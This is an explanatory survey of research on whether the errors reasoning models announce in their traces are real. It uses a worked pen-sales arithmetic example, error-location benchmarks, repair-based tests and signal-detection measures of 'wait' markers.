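# Whether the errors that reasoning models announce are the errors they made

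## What a model claims when it says it made a mistake

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. According to OpenAI's developer guide, the trace for one problem may be anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) long. Researchers divide traces into steps, which may be lines of calculation, sentences or complete thoughts, depending on the study.

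Partway through a trace, many models write "wait", "hmm" or "actually" and go back over earlier work. These revision markers do not all make the same claim. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) give examples from open models in *Inherited, Not Invented*. OLMo-3 writes "Wait, is that correct?" before it rechecks a step, which is only a question. General-Reasoner writes "Wait, there's a discrepancy here", which is an error announcement, meaning a statement that something earlier is wrong. A stated diagnosis is an error announcement that also gives the location or nature of the mistake.

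People often take these phrases for self-correction, largely because of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Guo, Yang and colleagues reported that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by rewarding correct final answers, suddenly began to use "wait" much more often during training. They printed a trace in which the model breaks off with "Wait, wait. Wait.", writes that this is an "aha moment" and starts the problem again. They took this as a sign that the model had learned to rethink.

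Later work found that models get most of this vocabulary from the text they are trained on. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero's training started, already wrote "Aha" and "wait" in its answers to mathematics questions. Kou and colleagues tracked the word "wait" through the training histories of many open models. In 18 runs of reinforcement learning (practice on problems, with a reward for right answers), the starting model lacked the word. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points across these runs, but the word stayed almost absent in 17 of them. By contrast, 13 of 14 models started using the word after fine-tuning on ready-made reasoning traces. Some reinforcement learning recipes make "wait" more frequent in models that already use it. Another recipe eliminated it from a small Qwen model's answers while accuracy rose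 from 41.0% to 77.6%.

So a model writes "wait, that is wrong" mainly because its training text contains such phrases, but the phrase can still indicate an error. Kou and colleagues also planted arithmetic errors in OLMo-3's working and found that revision markers followed the errors more often than they followed correct steps. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) reports that a model, when shown its own wrong reasoning with "Wait," added at the end, went on to write that it thought it had got it wrong. The admission was true, but the added word may have prompted it as much as the mistake did.

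d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, tested the stronger idea that a change of course partway through a trace is a working form of self-correction. They counted a shift only where the trace had both a cue such as "wait" and a material change of plan. About 6% of traces had one. On mathematics problems the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B was right in 14.4% of the traces with a shift and in 32.7% of those without. Hard problems could produce that gap by themselves, since a model in trouble has more reason to change course. When the comparison holds the problem fixed, the gap shrinks to about 8 points but does not vanish. These figures concern changes of course in general. They leave open whether the model was right about its mistake when it announced one.

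With many commercial products, outsiders cannot check whether the model made the error it announces, because they cannot see the raw reasoning trace. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, the readable "thinking" text is a summary written by a different model, and no setting returns the original. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, the summary is off by default. OpenAI's API does not return the text of reasoning tokens, and Google's *Gemini thinking* also describes summaries of the model's raw thoughts. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral as providers that showed the raw trace as of March 2026. A "wait" in a summary may be the summarising model's own wording, and a summary may omit a retracted step. Most experiments on announced errors therefore use open models, usually on mathematics, and their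 results may not apply to the strongest closed models.

A full trace is hard to read too. Chen and colleagues asked nine experienced users to find the errors in one, and four reported that they could not trace premises to conclusions, partly because of self-corrections and doubling back. A reader who cannot follow the trace has good reason to rely on the model's own statement of what went wrong.

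### Four claims in one diagnosis

A simple arithmetic problem shows what a model claims when it says it made a mistake. Twelve boxes hold 15 pens each. A quarter of the pens are defective, and a shop sells the rest in sets of 9 at 4 euros a set. How much money does the shop take in?

| Step | Correct trace | Trace with a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1. All pens | 12 × 15 = 180 | 12 × 15 = 180 |
| 2. Defective pens | 180 / 4 = 45 | 180 / 4 = 40 |
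| 3. Pens to sell | 180 − 45 = 135 | 180 − 40 = 140 |
| 4. Sets | 135 / 9 = 15 | 140 / 9 = 15.56 |
| 5. Takings in euros | 15 × 4 = 60 | 140 / 9 × 4 = 62.22 |

In the right-hand column, the mistake first occurs at step 2, its origin. Steps 3 and 4 apply correct arithmetic to a wrong number. The mistake becomes visible only at step 4, its point of exposure, because the shop cannot sell 0.56 of a set.

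Suppose the model stops there and writes that step 2 is wrong, that it divided badly, and that a quarter of 180 is 45. It has made four claims:

1. Something in the trace is wrong.
2. The mistake is at step 2.
3. The mistake is a slip in division (and not, for instance, a misreading of "a quarter").
4. Putting 45 in place of 40 fixes it.

Each claim can be false while others are true. The model might correctly place the error in step 2 but say that it had used the wrong fraction, when the error was of a different kind. It might identify both the place and the kind of error but then give 46, which is the wrong correction. Many announcements make fewer than four claims. The famous DeepSeek passage hardly makes the first. The model proposes to re-evaluate the problem but names no faulty step, and the lines of algebra above the passage are correct.

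Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models*, turned much the same four questions into separate tasks. They collected 1,800 solutions to word problems that were originally correct but that GPT-4 had rewritten to contain one error of a known type in a known step. The nine types include calculation errors, wrong units, wrong operators and missing steps. The researchers then asked eleven models whether a solution contained an error, which step was the first wrong one, what type of error it was, and what the correct answer was.

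GPT-4 did best. On the half of the set that came from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, it recognised that there was an error in 93.0% of cases, found the first wrong step in 84.3%, named the type of error in 51.6% and reached the corrected answer in 88.3%. So in more than a third of cases, it corrected the solution under one prompt but misidentified the type of error under another. GPT-3.5 recognised that there was an error in 54.7% of cases and located it in 14.7%.

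Those scores are now old, and they come from models marking prepared solutions rather than their own traces. Every solution in the set also contained an error, so a model that always reported a mistake would have scored full marks on the first task. The results do show that a model can be good at one of the four abilities and worse at another, so a good score on correction does not establish that a model can also locate an error or identify its type.

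### Six ways to go on from the same sum

Here are six continuations of the pen problem. The first five start from the trace with the mistake, after the model has reached 15.56 sets.

- **(a)** The model names step 2, replaces 40 with 45, reworks the later steps and gets 60. Its diagnosis is right and so is its repair, the change that removes the mistake and its consequences.
- **(b)** The model blames the subtraction in step 3, writes 135 there and gets 60. The subtraction was fine, since 180 − 40 is 140. This is a mislocated diagnosis: the trace does contain an error, but at another step. The 40 still stands at step 2 and no longer fits the 135 below it.
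- **(c)** The model blames step 1, leaves the 180 as it was, rounds 15.56 down to 15 and gets 60. The diagnosis is wrong, and the change has nothing to do with it.
- **(d)** The model announces a mistake and still answers 62.22. It is right that something is wrong, and nothing comes of it.
- **(e)** The model writes 135 with no comment and gets 60. This is a silent correction, and it offers no claim to check.
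- **(f)** In the correct trace, with 45, 135, 15 and 60 all in place, the model announces an error. This is a false alarm, and any step it goes on to name is the wrong one.

In case (c), rounding down is a sensible way to handle part of a set, but it gives the right answer only by luck. Any number of pens from 135 to 143 makes 15 full sets, so the rounding hides the mistake. If the model had written 30 defective pens instead of 40, it would have had 150 to sell, rounded 16.67 sets down to 16, and answered 64.

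In case (f), the false alarm only adds some text if the model recalculates and keeps its 45, but if the model "corrects" 45 to 40, it replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

A check of the final answer alone gives (a), (b), (c) and (e) the same mark, so it does not distinguish a model that found its mistake from one that blamed a sound step or said nothing. It fails (d) just as it would fail a trace in which the model noticed no error. Most mathematics benchmarks mark this way. So did the reward in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, which, as Guo and colleagues explain, placed no constraint on the reasoning itself. Such a reward is the same for (c) as for (a), so it puts no direct pressure on a diagnosis to be true. There may be indirect pressure, since a model that finds the real fault will also get the right answer on problems where rounding would not have hidden the error. The strength of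 that pressure can't be worked out from the reward and has to be found by measuring the diagnoses themselves.

### A true diagnosis and a diagnosis that does something

Diagnostic accuracy is agreement between a stated diagnosis and the trace, which someone who knows the correct working can check. It is present in case (a) but not in (b) or (c).

Causal faithfulness is a different property, which a stated diagnosis has if it helped produce the revision that follows it. A reader can't tell from the text whether it did, even in case (a). The sentence about step 2 may have led the model to write 45. But the model had the original question available throughout, and it might have worked out a quarter of 180 afresh and reached 60 without that sentence. The text would be the same either way, so to distinguish the two possibilities, an experimenter has to delete or alter the diagnosis, keep everything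 before it, and see whether the model still makes the revision.

A diagnosis can therefore correctly describe an error in the text and still have no effect on the answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) give an example that comes close in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* They changed numbers in the early part of a trace, left a later self-check correct, and asked the model for its answer. In one case the model ignored the correct check and gave a wrong answer; in another it followed the check and recovered. In the pen problem, the first result would look like a trace that has 40 at step 2, then a correct remark that the figure should be 45, and then 62.22 as the answer. There, a reader could see that the model had ignored the diagnosis, but when the answer is right, the trace looks the same whether or not the diagnosis had any effect.

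A diagnosis can also be false and still lead to a correction. Suppose that in case (b) the model would have carried 15.56 through to 62.22 if it had not written the sentence blaming the subtraction. That sentence is wrong about step 3, but it caused the model to go back, recalculate a quarter of 180, and write 135.

Some evidence suggests that a prompt to reconsider can help even if it contains no information about the error. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro ran Qwen2.5-1.5B on the 500 problems of the MATH-500 benchmark, then ran it again with an added cue that began "Wait, we need to reconsider," whether or not the first answer was wrong. Accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. A wrong answer became right in 50,574 pairs of attempts, and a right answer became wrong in 23,500. The cue was the same for every problem, so the gain cannot have come from the cue correctly identifying a particular mistake.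 But the cue was a general prompt to reconsider that did not name a step, and the second run may also have helped by giving the model another attempt at the problem. The experiment makes it plausible that a false diagnosis can be effective, but it does not show how often models write one unprompted.

Which property matters depends on what the reader wants from the trace. A student looking for the bad line in a calculation needs an accurate diagnosis, whether or not it affected the model. An overseer who wants to know why a model changed its answer needs a causally faithful diagnosis, and would be misled by an accurate one that had no effect on the model.

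## What counts as the actual error

To check the claim "the mistake is at step 2", a reader needs to know what counts as the mistake. Researchers have defined it as the first wrong step, the first step a checker objects to, or the step whose correction restores the right answer.

On the pen problem, the three definitions pick out different steps. The first wrong step is step 2, which has 40 instead of 45. A checker that ignores the arithmetic and tests only whether each result makes sense would object at step 4, which gives 15.56 sets. A repair would work at any of three steps, since writing 45 at step 2, 135 at step 3 or 15 at step 4 leads to the answer 60. A model that blames step 3 has therefore missed the first wrong step but named one where a repair would work.

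### The first wrong step

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions that twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote to mathematics problems, from school exercises to olympiad questions. Annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics marked the earliest wrong step in each solution, or marked the solution as free of errors. A step was wrong if it contained a false calculation, an invalid deduction or a misunderstood concept, or if it lacked a necessary condition or justification.

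They stopped at the earliest error because the status of later steps is debatable. In the pen trace, the subtraction 180 − 40 = 140 is correct, but 140 is not the number of good pens. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about sound recordings, instead marks a step as a propagated error if it relies on an earlier mistake. Under that rule, steps 3, 4 and 5 are all errors, and a model that identified step 3 as the error would at least have picked a faulty step.

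People often disagree about where a solution goes wrong. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three of at most five annotators gave it the same label, and they discarded about 30%. Among the faulty solutions they kept, the first three annotators all agreed on 66.7% of the school problems but only 47.8% of those from Omni-MATH, the hardest source. The labeled set therefore under-represents solutions whose error is hard to locate.

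Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, also found it difficult to locate errors, in this case with newer models. They labelled 237 physics solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems. In a pilot, pairs of annotators agreed 85.9% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but 43.4% of the time on the exact step. In the main study, physicists labelled the solutions, and two language models separately debated where the errors were. Where both methods identified a step, they matched in 51.4% of solutions, compared with 15.1% expected by chance. The lead author then settled the disagreements without seeing which method had produced which label.

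Studies also use different rules for what counts as an error. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error, whereas Yeadon and colleagues accept a plausible claim even if the trace gives no support for it. The first error in the same trace can therefore fall at different steps under the two rules.

Another difference, which matters more for announced errors, is whether an error still counts once it has been corrected. Yeadon and colleagues label the earliest false statement even if the trace later repairs it. *LongRCA Bench* (2026), which covers long runs by AI agents (models that carry out tasks through a series of actions), excludes any error that the agent corrects before the end. *InT* (2026) applies a similar rule to reasoning traces. Excluding corrected errors makes sense for explaining failures, but if a model announced and fixed an error in step 2, there would be no labeled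 error there to check the announcement against.

### Where an error enters and where it shows

An automatic checker, usually another language model, often goes through a trace in order, checks whether each step follows from the problem and the earlier steps, and reports the first one that fails. In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that the mistake can enter earlier and only show at the reported step. Their alternative, Progression-aware Reasoning Origin (PRO), is a sequence of prompts to an ordinary language model and needs no extra training.

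PRO tests each step in two directions. The test of incoming support asks whether the problem and the accepted earlier steps justify the step. The test of outgoing compatibility asks whether the step is a valid basis for the next one. Steps that pass on the incoming side and fail on the outgoing side form the mismatch set. If a checker overlooks the slip in the division, its verdicts on the pen trace might look like this:

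| Step | Incoming support | Outgoing compatibility |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 180 pens | Yes | Yes |
| 2. 40 defective | Yes (the checker overlooks the slip) | Yes, since step 3 subtracts 40 correctly |
| 3. 140 to sell | Yes | No, since 140 pens do not fill whole sets |
| 4. 15.56 sets | No | Makes no difference |

The mismatch set contains only step 3. A checker that reads forwards rejects step 4, and one that also looks one step ahead stops at step 3, so neither flags step 2.

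Let I(i) be 1 if step i has incoming support and 0 if not, and let O(i) record outgoing compatibility in the same way. Forward checking stops at the smallest i with I(i) = 0. The exposure point is the smallest i with I(i) = 0 or O(i) = 0. Wang and colleagues prove that the exposure point never comes later than the forward rejection, since any step with I(i) = 0 meets both conditions, and that it can come earlier. They also prove that no rule based on incoming verdicts alone can always find the exposure point, because two traces can have identical incoming verdicts and different outgoing ones. Neither theorem shows that looking ahead finds the origin of an error. Because the outgoing test covers only the next step, an error whose consequences appear much later can pass both tests.

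PRO therefore adds two stages. It first splits the steps around a mismatch into smaller units and checks them again, in case the steps were too coarse. The earliest problem that remains becomes an anchor. The language model then lists at most five possible origins from the whole trace, including the anchor, rewrites each candidate and repeats the tests on the rewritten step. PRO uses a final prompt to choose among the candidates.

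One drawback of the rewriting test is that a corrected step 2, with 45, would have incoming support but would clash with an unchanged step 3 that still subtracts 40. Wang and colleagues treat the test's result as only one piece of evidence for the final ranking. With Qwen2.5-32B, PRO found the first wrong step in 68.1% of faulty ProcessBench traces, but in only 44.9% without that ranking and 58.9% without the outgoing test.

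PRO's gains over GoV, a method that reads only forwards, are small on natural mistakes. On the 400 ProcessBench solutions from GSM8K, PRO located between 68.1% and 80.7% of errors, depending on the model, and GoV located between 68.1% and 79.7%. The two methods tied when run with Qwen2.5-32B. PRO's largest lead was 5.8 points, with Qwen2.5-72B, but there it also rejected more sound solutions than GoV did.

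On 450 medical traces, PRO led GoV by 8 to 15 points, but it still located only 27.1% to 42.2% of the errors and again rejected more of the sound traces than GoV did. In one case about childhood diabetes, step 2 introduced an unsupported causal claim, and steps 3 and 4 read well. Step 5 then mentioned beta cells that produce furosemide, a diuretic, when beta cells actually produce insulin. GoV identified step 5 as the error, while PRO identified step 2.

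Half of these medical traces are copies in which the researchers inserted an error, and the label marks where they inserted it. The researchers know exactly what they changed, but the label is correct only if the original had no earlier error. Yeadon and colleagues also warn that inserted errors may not resemble the ones that models make.

A third test used sums over triangles of numbers, where a larger triangle means a longer chain of dependent steps. With Llama 3.3-70B, PRO's accuracy fell from 98.37% at depth 2 to 56.54% at depth 8, while GoV's fell from 99.40% to 46.62%. PRO thus went from about 1 point behind GoV to about 10 points ahead, as expected if errors show up further from their origin in longer chains. But a deeper triangle also has more steps to choose from, which alone would lower both scores.

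Other work suggests that the distance can be large. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports that in failed runs by coding agents, the median decisive error came at step 7 and the median first visible sign of failure at about step 16. Yeadon and colleagues also had eight models judge the physics traces with the later steps hidden. The models named the right step in 19.6% of faulty traces on average, compared with 26.1% when they saw the whole trace. The hidden steps may not be the only reason for the drop, since a model that gives a verdict at every step also has more chances to flag an error too early.

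### The step whose repair restores success

*HPFA* (2026) defines the root cause of a failed trace as the earliest step whose replacement can recover the right outcome when all later steps are regenerated. Taken literally, this definition can pick out a correct step. If the error at step 2 of the pen trace happened by chance, replacing step 1 and regenerating the rest will often produce 45 and reach 60, so step 1 would qualify as the root cause. A repair test therefore has to separate the effect of the repair from the effect of regenerating the later steps.

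Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, do this with a placebo. They study agents in the simulated back office of an online shop, which look up orders, pay refunds and send emails, while a program checks the final state of the shop's records. From the failed runs they kept 62 in which the failure was systematic and not a stroke of bad luck. Another model, the diagnoser, then reads the whole run, learns that it failed, and names one step and one replacement action. The researchers restore the shop to its state just before that step, carry out the new action and let the original agent continue alone, five times. They do the same five times with the agent's old action. The score, in percentage points, is

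causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the old action.

The subtraction matters because restarting from a randomly chosen step with the old action succeeded 27.7% of the time. Of the 13 diagnosers, Grok 4.7 scored highest at 51.3 points (95% interval 40 to 63) and Claude Haiku 5.5 lowest at 32.3. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking is weak evidence that any model is better than another. On five of the 62 runs, all 13 models failed.

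Under this standard, a diagnoser can earn credit without finding where the failure began. In one failed run, the agent had sent a customer a faulty email at step 43. Grok 4.7 replaced the email, and all five continuations succeeded, compared with one of five for the old email. Claude Fable 5.1 went back to step 34 and made the agent look up an order, and three of five succeeded, compared with none. Both answers earn credit. Canale and Soulis openly accept that if an agent skips a policy document at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40, a repair at either step counts. The diagnoser's written explanation is not scored, so a model could describe the failure wrongly and still do well.

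The study has limits, most of which Canale and Soulis list. It covers one simulated environment, and one small model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, produced 41 of the 62 failed runs. The intervals extend about 10 points on each side, the Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting, and the test allows only one replacement action. The study also has models diagnose another model's actions, not lines of reasoning in their own traces.

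The same kind of test works on reasoning. In *Learning Heterogeneous Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models to write out a search through a puzzle. They then corrected the first wrong entry in 767 failed searches and let the models continue. The models succeeded 45.4% of the time, compared with 16.5% when they tried again from the same point without the correction. The researchers also tested corrections to errors that models made repeatedly on hard questions. For Qwen3.8-27B, one correction raised success by 24.4 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but by only 0.7 points on questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

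That second figure is a problem for the repair-based definition. A line can be false even if correcting it rescues almost no runs, because the model may go on to make other mistakes. Success after a repair is better evidence than failure, but it does not single out one step. *TrajAudit* (2026) corrected the human-labelled step in 30 failed coding runs, and all 30 then succeeded. This shows that the labelled step contributed to the failure in each run, but not that it was the only cause.

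The first wrong step is the better standard for judging a diagnosis such as "step 2 is wrong", because that diagnosis is about the text. Repair tests suit a different claim, that changing step 2 would have been enough to correct the answer.

### Traces with several errors, or none that anyone can place

**Two independent errors.** Suppose the pen trace also prices a set at 5 euros in step 5. A model that announces the price mistake has identified a real error, but a comparison with the label "step 2" would mark it wrong. A repair test may find nothing, because correcting step 2 to 45 still leads to a wrong total, 75 euros, if the model repeats the wrong price. Traces with several independent errors seem to be common. In *FoE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), language models found the errors in solutions by Qwen3-8B and linked each error to any earlier one that led to it. The model's first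 attempt at a problem contained on average 1.1 errors with no link to an earlier one on GSM8K, 3.9 on MATH-500 and 6.9 on the AIME 2025 competition problems. These counts depend on the judging model and on the threshold for a link, but they suggest that on hard problems there is often no single error to label. Many labelling schemes still allow only one. *SearchAuditor* (2026), for instance, assigns each failed run exactly one root cause, however many flaws it has.

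**Errors that cancel.** If step 2 has 40 instead of 45 and step 3 then has 180 − 40 = 135, both steps are wrong but the final answer is still 60. Step 2 is the first wrong step, but it did not cause a wrong answer, and correcting only the subtraction would change the answer to 62.22. In ProcessBench, 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions with right answers contained a faulty step, as did 51.8% of those from Omni-MATH.

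Most such errors probably do not cancel anything. Yeadon and colleagues sorted the 24 traces of this kind in their set. In eight, the error was in an exploratory branch or was later repaired. In seven it was in a side remark, and in another seven it was too small to change the answer. The argument itself failed in only two. One of these concerned whether a mute raises or lowers a violin's resonance frequency. The model argued from a fall in amplitude, which was the wrong quantity, but the frequency also falls, so the answer was right. If a model announced an error in one of these traces, the announcement could be correct even though the final answer was right.

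A solution can follow a wrong plan even if every line in it is true. For example, a shorter solution computes 12 × 15 = 180, then 180 / 9 = 20, then 20 × 4 = 80, but never removes the defective pens. An annotator could blame the second line because the shop does not have 20 sets to sell, but the line states only that 180 / 9 = 20. Zheng and colleagues discarded solutions that had a wrong answer but no error the annotators could find. These made up less than 1%, perhaps because their rules count a missing condition as an error. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), which covers failures in groups of agents, has annotators pick one agent even if none made an obvious mistake. Some labels of that kind record only a convention. In the pen example, "I forgot the defective pens" would be an accurate diagnosis, although it names no step.

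Which step contains the error can depend on how the solution is divided. If the model writes steps 2 to 4 of the pen problem as one line, the mistake is made and becomes visible in the same step. If it halves 180 to get 90 and then halves 90 to get 40, the first halving is correct and the error is in a later step. Zheng and colleagues had a language model divide all solutions into paragraphs of similar scope before annotation. Yeadon and colleagues kept each model's own step numbering. In their pilot, agreement rose from 43.4% to 64.3% when they also accepted neighbouring steps, so part of the disagreement was about where steps begin and end. But accepting neighbouring steps also makes a lucky guess more likely.

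### The fault in the text and its cause

A model can correctly identify which step is wrong and still give a cause that the trace doesn't support. "Step 2 should be 45" is a claim about the text, but "I misread the question" is a claim about the computation that produced the text, and readers may not be able to check it from the trace. Step 2 of the pen trace has 180 / 4, which is the right operation, so nothing there suggests a misreading. If it had 180 / 3 = 60, a reader could see that the model had used the wrong fraction, but not whether it had processed the question wrongly or had processed it correctly and gone wrong only when it wrote the line.

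Work on coding agents suggests that a run can go wrong before the agent writes any faulty code. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) uses replays to find the step at which a run loses its chance of success. In 35 of 47 runs, this step came no later than the agent's first edit, and it was usually a step where the agent was reading. Only 6% of these steps were edits, compared with 31% of the steps that judges had labelled decisive. The judges more often picked the step where the wrong idea appeared in the code.

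Li, Song and colleagues provide some evidence about what causes errors in reasoning traces. They had GPT-6 Astra locate 3,197 errors in failed traces by Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A second model confirmed 87.5% of a sample of 48, so some of the 3,197 may not be errors. For each error, they then gave the model that made it the same small operation as a separate question four times. The models repeated only 15.55% of the errors in at least half of the attempts. Most of these errors therefore did not come from lasting gaps in ability. If a model explained one of them by writing that it did not know the rule, this result would count against that explanation.

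The result does not identify what caused the mistake, which might have been the surrounding text or chance in the choice of words. To test the claim "I misread the question", an experimenter could reword only the question and see whether the error goes away, or look for the misreading in the network's internal activity.

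## Announcements with no error behind them or no change after them

The first claim in a diagnosis is that the trace contains an error. This is the easiest of the four claims to check because the checker only has to know whether there is an error, not which step is wrong. The claim is false when a model announces an error in a trace that has none. A model can also fail to announce a real error, or announce one and then change nothing.

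### Markers after planted errors

Kou and colleagues ran the most direct test by planting errors in solutions and counting the revision markers that followed. For each problem, they prepared two openings of a solution, one correct and the other identical except for a single arithmetic error. In the pen problem, one opening could end with 180 / 4 = 45 and the other with 180 / 4 = 40. A model continued both, and the researchers recorded whether a revision marker appeared within two sentences. If markers are more common after the faulty openings, the error is the reason, because nothing else differs between the two.

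The hit rate (HR) is the share of faulty openings after which a marker appears, and the false-alarm rate (FA) is the same share for correct openings. A model that wrote "wait" after every step would have a hit rate of 100%, so the hit rate means little by itself. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology for measuring how well someone notices a faint signal, combines the two rates into a sensitivity d′ and a criterion c:

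d′ = z(HR) − z(FA)

c = −½ × [z(HR) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1, and 16% gives about −1. d′ is 0 if markers are equally common after faulty and correct openings, and it grows as the two rates move apart. The criterion measures how freely the model writes markers. It is 0 when the model misses errors as often as it raises false alarms, positive when it writes markers more sparingly, and negative when it writes them more freely.

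One of the models, OLMo-3 7B RL-Zero, was trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics without first being fine-tuned on reasoning traces. In its final version, "wait" appeared after 73.7% of the faulty openings and 25.4% of the correct ones. The z values for these rates are 0.63 and −0.66, so d′ is 0.63 + 0.66 = 1.29 and c is about 0.01.

"Wait" is therefore nearly three times as likely after an error as after correct work. The share of "waits" that follow an error also depends on how common errors are. Half of the openings in the experiment were faulty, so about 74% of the "waits" came after an error. If only one opening in ten were faulty, then among 1,000 openings, "wait" would follow about 74 of the 100 faulty ones and about 229 of the 900 correct ones, and only 24% of the "waits" would come after an error. With one faulty opening in a hundred, the figure would be about 3%. Most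 steps that a capable model writes are presumably correct, so a reader who took every "wait" as a sign of an error would usually be wrong.

Kou and colleagues had predicted that reinforcement learning would loosen the link between markers and errors, with more false alarms and no gain in sensitivity. The results for RL-Zero contradicted them:

| Model | Markers counted | d′ before and after | c before and after |
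|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B RL-Zero | "Wait" only | 0.77 → 1.29 | 0.46 → 0.01 |
| OLMo-3 7B RL-Zero | Any | 0.57 → 1.09 | 0.11 → −0.24 |
| OLMo-3 7B Think | Any | 0.82 → 1.02 | −0.14 → −0.19 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B Think | Any | 0.97 → 0.86 | −0.20 → −0.05 |

Before reinforcement learning, "wait" followed 47.1% of faulty openings and 19.9% of correct ones. Training halved the share of missed errors, from about 53% to 26%, but raised the rate of false alarms by 5.5 points. A single "wait" therefore became only slightly more informative. If one opening in ten were faulty, the share of markers that follow an error would rise from 21% to 24%. Reinforcement learning changed the figures much less for the two Think models, which had already learned from reasoning traces. The value of "wait" as evidence of an error therefore has to be measured for each model and each stage of its training.

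The test has limits. A planted arithmetic error is probably easier to notice than a misread question or a bad plan. A model that catches the error three sentences later gets no credit. The test also counts markers of every kind, so "Wait, is that correct?" after a correct step counts as a false alarm, even though the question doesn't assert that there is an error.

Kou and colleagues also tested whether the word "Wait" itself makes a model change correct work. They took traces in which the model had originally continued from a correct step without revising, cut them after that step, inserted either "Wait," or the neutral filler "Next,", and let the model continue. The final RL-Zero model changed the value no more often after "Wait," than after "Next," (a difference of −1.2 points, 95% interval −4.5 to 2.0).

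That result offers no reassurance, because the program that detected changed values did not work. Another model checked 50 of the changes the program had flagged and confirmed only five. Labels from a language model point the other way, marking revisions after 20.8% of the inserted "Wait,"s and 5.5% of the "Next,"s, but these labels agreed poorly with human ones. Kou and colleagues call the test inconclusive.

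### Doubts in natural traces

Planted errors also don't show how often a model doubts correct work that nobody has tampered with. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined self-corrections by four open reasoning models on mathematics problems, with GPT-5 as the judge. They distinguish reactive corrections, which respond to a visible problem such as a contradiction or a failed check, from proactive ones, which start from doubt alone. In the pen problem, a model that goes back because it has reached 15.56 sets is correcting reactively. If it rechecks the division straight after step 2, before anything looks wrong, the correction is proactive.

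Kim and colleagues then asked how many of the proactive corrections came in a trace that had in fact gone wrong:

| Model family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (7B and 32B) | 37.3% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3 (8B and 14B) | 20.5% | 15.8% |

The average is 24.4%, so about three in four of these doubts concerned work that was right. The match with the 24% calculated above is a coincidence, since that figure depends on an assumed error rate. Within each family, the larger model did worse. This could happen even if larger models are no worse at detecting errors, because a model that makes fewer errors but doubts its work about as often will have a smaller share of justified doubts. The measure can also overstate how many doubts were justified, because it credits a model for doubting a correct step if there was an error elsewhere in the trace.

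Kim and colleagues argue that such doubts are worth having even if most are unfounded. Many wrong traces never produce a contradiction, so a model that waits for one will carry its mistake through to the answer. In the four reasoning models, 22% to 35% of the corrections in traces that went wrong and recovered were proactive. In models without reasoning training, fewer than 1% of answers contained any recovery, and nearly all of those recoveries were reactive.

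They tested the argument on failed attempts by two base models, Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base. They cut each attempt at 20%, 50%, 80% or 90% of its length and let the model continue, either directly or after a short sentence such as "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right." The added sentence did not identify the error, so the model had to find it. About 15% of the failed attempts reached the right answer with such a sentence, while attempts cut at 90% almost never did without one.

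This supports the claim that doubt can help, but every attempt in the experiment had failed, so the doubt was always justified. The experiment can't show how many right answers the same sentence would make wrong. The earlier test by d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro added a cue to both right and wrong answers, and the second attempt lost almost one right answer for every two it gained.

### Errors that a model passes over

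A model that doesn't flag an error may be unable to recognise it, or may be able to but not do so. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these possibilities by placing the same error, word for word, either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, which the model then continued. When the user's message gave 3 as the answer to "1 + 1", one model corrected it to 2. When the 3 was in the model's own reply, the model ended the reply without correcting it.

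The benchmark has three sets of problems: 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, 1,313 school word problems with planted errors in the reasoning, and 448 problems with errors that language models had really made. Tsui defines the blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A value of 100% means the model never reaches the right answer when the error is in its own reply. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%, so most of the time the models could have corrected the error but did not.

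Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. DeepSeek-V3-0324's accuracy on errors in its own replies rose from 56.7% to 90.2%, almost the same as the 90.8% of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-0528. Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode off, rose from 11.7% to 86.8%. But every problem in the benchmark contains an error, so these figures correspond to the hit rate in Kou and colleagues' test. The benchmark can't measure a false-alarm rate, so a model that revised everything after "Wait" would do very well.

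Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. The typical example in the ordinary instruction datasets Tsui examined contained no words such as "wait" or "hold on", while the typical example contained 30 in one large collection of reasoning traces and 170 in another. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 reasoning traces cut its blind spot by 76%. This fits Kou and colleagues' finding that models get the word "wait" from such traces.

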